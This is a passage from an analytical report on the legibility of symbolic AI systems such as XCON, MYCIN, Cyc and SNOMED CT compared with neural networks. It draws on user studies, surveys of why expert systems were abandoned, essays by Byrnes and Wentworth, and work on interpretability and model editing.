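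Lipton's argument shows that readable notation doesn't guarantee that a large system will be understandable. It doesn't show that a large symbolic system and a large network are equally hard to understand, because he compared an unwieldy rule list with a compact network, whereas the networks behind language models have billions of weights. Understanding also depends on expertise. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review that Clancey co-wrote, repeats Ed Felten's point that specialists can understand an algorithm well even when it is too complex for a layperson.

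### Questions people answered about trees and rules

Programs that learn decision trees or rules from data usually measure clarity by size, counting leaves or conditions and rating smaller models as clearer. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014) calls measures based only on such counts over-simplistic, and cites user studies in which these measures led to models that people could not follow.

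In *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), Rok Piltaver and his colleagues then tested which features of a tree matter. They analysed 69 people's answers to questions about trees that differed in their number of leaves, their depth and the number of branches at each point. The most important influence was how far down the tree a person had to look to answer a question. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of the whole model and the length of one path through it.

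Layout also affects how well people can use the knowledge. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, had people solve problems using the same kind of knowledge laid out as a table, a tree or a list of rules. They answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with the table. ONCOCIN's builders had also reported a preference for tables in 1982.

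Other user studies found that a few long rules are harder to understand than many short ones of the same total length, and that people have more trouble with rules that conflict with what they already believe. GARVAN-ES1's rule with 19 tests would have been hard to understand because of its length, whatever the size of the rule base.

These experiments used models small enough to show on a screen, and mostly asked people to work out or compare results. The maintainers of XCON had to predict what would happen if they changed one of several thousand rules. The experiments don't show how quickly such predictions get harder as the number of rules rises from a hundred to ten thousand.

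### Expert systems as ordinary software

One can accept all the troubles in the record and still deny that they show anything special about symbolic AI. Meir Lehman, who studied how IBM's operating system OS/360 changed from one release to the next, began formulating his laws of software evolution in the 1970s to describe conventional programs. Two of them fit XCON closely. A program that does a job in the world has to keep changing, or its users become less and less satisfied with it. It also becomes more complex as people change it, unless somebody works to simplify it.

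XCON's later figures seem to fit those laws. *Knowledge Engineering for Configuration Systems* (Friedrich, Jannach and colleagues, 2014) summarises Barker and O'Connor's report, published after XCON had been in use for ten years. By then XCON had more than 10,000 rules and a database of more than 30,000 parts, and Digital changed about 40 per cent of the rules each year. Different business groups had begun using the system, and each wanted new functions and connections to other software. Demands like these would cause problems for a payroll program too.

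The best evidence about what ended expert systems comes from a survey. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, took an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue and traced them by telephone. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. In general, the short-lived ones had not failed technically or economically. Gill found that the most significant causes were managerial:

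- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The move from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

Others who looked back on the industry gave similar reasons. In the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting*, people who had worked in the industry discussed management, companies' revenue models and the lack of standards, though they also mentioned the complexity of the systems. In *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995) advised companies to pay attention to users' attitudes, the choice of experts and the effect on people's jobs.

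*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, a more encouraging count. But it relied on publications, and companies seldom publish an article when they stop using a system. Gill started from a list of systems compiled five years before he learned what had happened to them, so his figures are a better guide to how long systems lasted.

The rules may still be to blame despite Gill's findings, because two of his managerial causes may themselves be legibility problems. Losing a developer does most harm when nobody else can understand the program. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN to learn what the conditions in its rules were for, and Digital's engineers needed about a year to take over XCON. A survey would probably record a failed handover as a staffing or maintenance problem. To find the underlying cause, Gill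 would have needed to ask the people who took over whether they could understand the program.

Friedrich and colleagues reply more directly. They accept that configuration knowledge changes often whatever notation is used, but also blame the rule-based method for the problems XCON's maintainers had, including side effects between rules and the mixing of product facts with advice about searching.

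Later configurators describe a product as components that connect at fixed points, called ports. Advice about how to search, such as filling a frame from left to right, is still necessary, but engineers can write it separately from the product description, and a mistake in it cannot make a forbidden product legal. Friedrich and colleagues think this structure makes a knowledge base easier to understand and maintain because its entries correspond to physical parts. One group of developers estimated that such an approach had cut the cost of building their configurator by up to 60 per cent, though Friedrich and colleagues call this estimate anecdotal.

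The Hubble planning program is hard for both sides to explain. In 1986, Bobrow and colleagues recommended writing knowledge directly in a language such as Lisp when the knowledge base was small and didn't need to change often. The Space Telescope Science Institute instead moved from rules to Lisp after its rule base had grown large, and found maintenance much easier. If the trouble had come only from ordinary software decay, changing the notation should have mattered less. But the move also went against the builders' original expectation that explicit rules would be most useful where knowledge was extensive and often changed.

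### Letting language models write the entries

Some people blame the labour of writing knowledge bases by hand. Dhar wrote that a knowledge engineer had to define every relationship manually and consider how the engine would use it, and that this bottleneck pushed researchers towards programs that learn from data. If a language model can do the writing, perhaps the old approach is worth trying again.

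In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that a system that does research will need to combine neural learning with logic, probability and formal records of its work. He notes that language models can translate between natural and formal languages. Lenat and Marcus similarly suggested that language models could propose assertions for Cyc.

Ross King has practical experience with such combinations. His machine Adam, which studied the genes of yeast, stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses in logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. King therefore has good reason to value explicit logic, but he also has a stake in its success.

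Builders had programs that could write rules long before language models existed. King describes Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program that learned rules from examples for interpreting mass spectra, which chemists use to identify molecules. Induct later learned rules from the thyroid cases. These programs needed tables of data, while a language model can start from a textbook.

The laboratories that use ripple-down rules offer a partial test of what happens when rules become quick to write. Their pathologists reportedly need about a minute to write each rule by hand, so writing is hardly a bottleneck. This speed made the rule bases bigger, and any protection from unexpected effects came from confining each correction to one branch.

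Someone also has to check what a language model writes. If a model had written Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions, a reviewer spending one minute on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Reviewers could check a sample or use a second program to look for contradictions, but neither would reliably catch a false statement that contradicts nothing else in the knowledge base. SRI's engineers missed such statements in their own entries for Project Halo, even though the entries were easy to read.

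Language models could still help with work that earlier maintainers found too tedious to keep up. A model could search for near-identical copies of a rule, such as those that McDermott's rule splitting left in XCON, or record the purpose of each condition when an engineer adds it. Clancey could have used such a record in place of his long interviews. But a model that wrote the record later, from the rule alone, might give a sensible reason that was not the author's. It would very likely mention children's teeth for the tetracycline rule, but it might invent a medical reason for a condition that someone added to control the order of questions.

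The recent studies of language models on SNOMED CT and other ontologies looked at how well the models derive links and propose missing ones. A model could do both well without making the vocabulary any easier for maintainers to understand. To test whether King's kind of proposal would produce a legible knowledge base, researchers would have to give people one knowledge base written by a model and another written by experts, then compare how well they could find faults and predict the effects of changes in each.

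### Byrnes on the colour of tyres

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a system that knows enough about the world will be hard to understand however people build it. He wrote *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025) in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had criticised systems made of billions of inscrutable numbers. Byrnes got the impression that Yudkowsky thought engineers had chosen badly in using those numbers, and asked what they could have chosen instead.

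He puts the problem as a question about tyres. Have the programmers written the fact that tyres are usually black directly into the system?

- **If they have,** they must also have written a vast number of similar facts, along with exceptions for unusual tyres and muddy ones. The result would be so long and complicated that nobody could understand it. Byrnes cites Liu's history of Cyc here.
- **If they haven't,** they must have written a program that learns such facts. That program may be short and clear, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, an early large language model. What it learned was not.

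Byrnes thinks changing the notation would not make a model like GPT-3 easier to understand. He imagines replacing its 175 billion numbers with a diagram of 175 billion arrows. Each arrow would show how strongly one unnamed thing affects another, so a reader could look up any of them and still learn almost nothing.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that readable symbols can even be misleading. His example is a small diagram in which the season affects rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The calculations would be the same if every label were a random string, though the labels make the diagram look easy to understand. Drew McDermott had made the same point in 1976. Wentworth adds that interpreting a model means working out what its parts correspond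 to in the world, which a label doesn't establish. Someone who finds a part labelled "tree" still has to check that it responds to trees, just as they would with part of a neural network. He thinks unlabelled networks at least make it obvious that we don't know what their parts represent.

Byrnes agreed with much of this, but thought the title of Wentworth's essay went too far, because the number of parts matters. A model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parts is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000. But if the models have a trillion and a quadrillion parts, neither is understandable, and the thousandfold difference in size hardly helps.

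The labels in a hand-built knowledge base are also more useful than Wentworth's example suggests. They record what the author meant, so a maintainer can check the program's behaviour against it. Rector and colleagues could recognise that SNOMED CT had heart attacks in the wrong place only because the concept had a name. A program that invented its own concepts would not provide this check, so the argument is stronger for learned symbolic systems than for hand-written ones.

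In online discussion of these ideas, a researcher in probabilistic programming, which represents knowledge as programs that handle uncertainty, raised another objection, citing the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and a simulator of epidemics. All are large models of part of the world that teams can understand and improve, even if no one person understands the whole. But each covers a subject for which people already had good theories, such as optics. There is no comparable theory of manners or of how a mathematician picks a promising approach to a problem.

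One reader commenting on Byrnes's post argued that engineers make complex things secure by restricting how they build them, and that proving anything about an arbitrary finished object is far harder. SNOMED CT's restricted logic is a modest example of this approach, though the restriction also prevents its classifier from detecting contradictions.

Another suggestion was that only a system's goals need to be legible, and that the rest, such as its knowledge of tyres, can be messy. Digital attempted something similar with RIME, when it separated XCON's control from its knowledge of computers. The goals would still have to refer to concepts in the messy part, such as people or harm, and someone would have to find those concepts and check what they covered. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, warns that an elegant central algorithm is not necessarily safe, though he expects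 a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms.

Cyc is weaker evidence for Byrnes than it may appear, because Liu's history mostly covers Lenat's larger goal rather than whether people could understand the entries. Cyc also never contained enough knowledge about the world to be the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

### An exact trace and a single correction

Lenat and Marcus defended Cyc on the grounds that it could list the assertions behind an answer. According to Dhar, an expert system stores a relationship in one self-contained piece, whereas a neural network spreads it across its weights. A person can therefore find the piece responsible for a mistake in an expert system and change it.

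An example from Friedrich and colleagues shows how far a program can take this. An engineer has a knowledge base for configuring personal computers with two kinds of motherboard, silver and diamond, and adds a third, the universal board. Four of the statements are now:

1. Every universal board is a motherboard.
2. No universal board is a silver board.
3. No universal board is a diamond board.
4. Every motherboard is a silver board or a diamond board.

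The engineer forgot to mention universal boards in statement 4, so any order for one is impossible. Statement 1 makes the board a motherboard, statement 4 requires it to be silver or diamond, and statements 2 and 3 exclude both.

A diagnosis program starts from an order that the knowledge base ought to accept but rejects, and looks for statements that could be at fault. In this example, removing any one of four statements would make the order possible, so all four are suspects. A better test order shortens the list. The universal board is meant to hold two types of processor together, but other statements forbid the first type on a silver board and the second on a diamond board. If the test order includes both processors, removing statement 2 no longer makes it possible, because the board would have to be silver, which rules out the first processor. Removing statement 3 also fails, because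 the board would have to be diamond, which rules out the second. Only statements 1 and 4 remain as suspects, and an engineer who reads them will see which one is wrong.

Explicit entries help here even if nobody reads the whole knowledge base. The engineer needs good test orders, a program to narrow the search, and enough knowledge of motherboards to judge the two statements that remain. Friedrich and colleagues note that ordinary debugging tools, which step through a program line by line, help little with many reasoning engines, so builders had to invent tools like this one. They also found that most configurators still had very limited support for testing.

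Researchers have made some progress towards similar abilities in neural networks. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues showed that they could alter a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but later tests found that such edits often failed to change other facts that should have changed as a result. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which one of its models reached particular answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. The researchers worked on a simplified copy of the network, which may differ from the original, and found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer methods may do better, but MYCIN's traces were complete and exact from the start.

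Symbolic systems fulfil the second half of the promise less well. Someone can always change one entry, but the change can affect others, as it did at the parcel depot and among MYCIN's uncertain rules. In SNOMED CT, a false link can also remain after the correction if it has a second justification. Most of the entries discussed in this report were separate pieces of text whose effects depended on one another, so Dhar's term "self-contained" is too generous for them.

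A trace also covers only the part of a system that reasons with symbols. If a language model translates a doctor's question into logic and a symbolic engine answers it, the trace will record the engine's reasoning exactly. But if the model mistranslates the question, the answer will be wrong even though every step in the trace is correct. A person can catch this by reading the translated question, which is probably the most useful thing to show the user.

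### What the evidence can separate

The best-supported advantage of symbolic systems is that they can produce an exact trace of their reasoning. This follows from how the engines work and doesn't depend on a builder's opinion. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, for example, could compute justifications for SNOMED CT without having written it. Neither Project Halo nor Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors measured whether such traces lead people to better decisions.

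The effects of notation and size are harder to separate. PROSE seems to have been easier to maintain than XCON, but it was also smaller. The Hubble program gives the cleanest comparison because the same institute did the same job in two notations, but the second version's developers could use what they had learned from the first. These cases are enough to reject the idea that only size matters, but not to tell how much of the trouble would remain in the best notation at ten or a hundred times the size.

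The record also doesn't show whether bad management or illegible rules were to blame, since either could cause a failed handover. No system in the record could settle the argument about tyres. Cyc, the largest example, fell far short of an adult's knowledge, so Byrnes's claim and his critics' hopes both concern systems that the builders of these knowledge bases never managed to produce.

Most of the reports came from people who had built the system they described or worked for the company that sold it. They usually knew what the entries meant, so they were poor judges of how easily a stranger could understand them. The systems are also an unrepresentative sample, because people wrote most about those that were unusually successful, large or disappointing.

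A direct experiment on SNOMED CT would need fairly few resources. Mueller and colleagues recommend testing explanations of AI by asking people to predict a system's decisions and then interviewing them. Researchers could show newcomers a proposed edit, ask which links it will change, and then run the classifier for the exact answer. Repeating this on extracts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 concepts would show how quickly predictions worsen as a knowledge base grows. Writing the same extracts in a second notation would show whether the decline depends on the notation.
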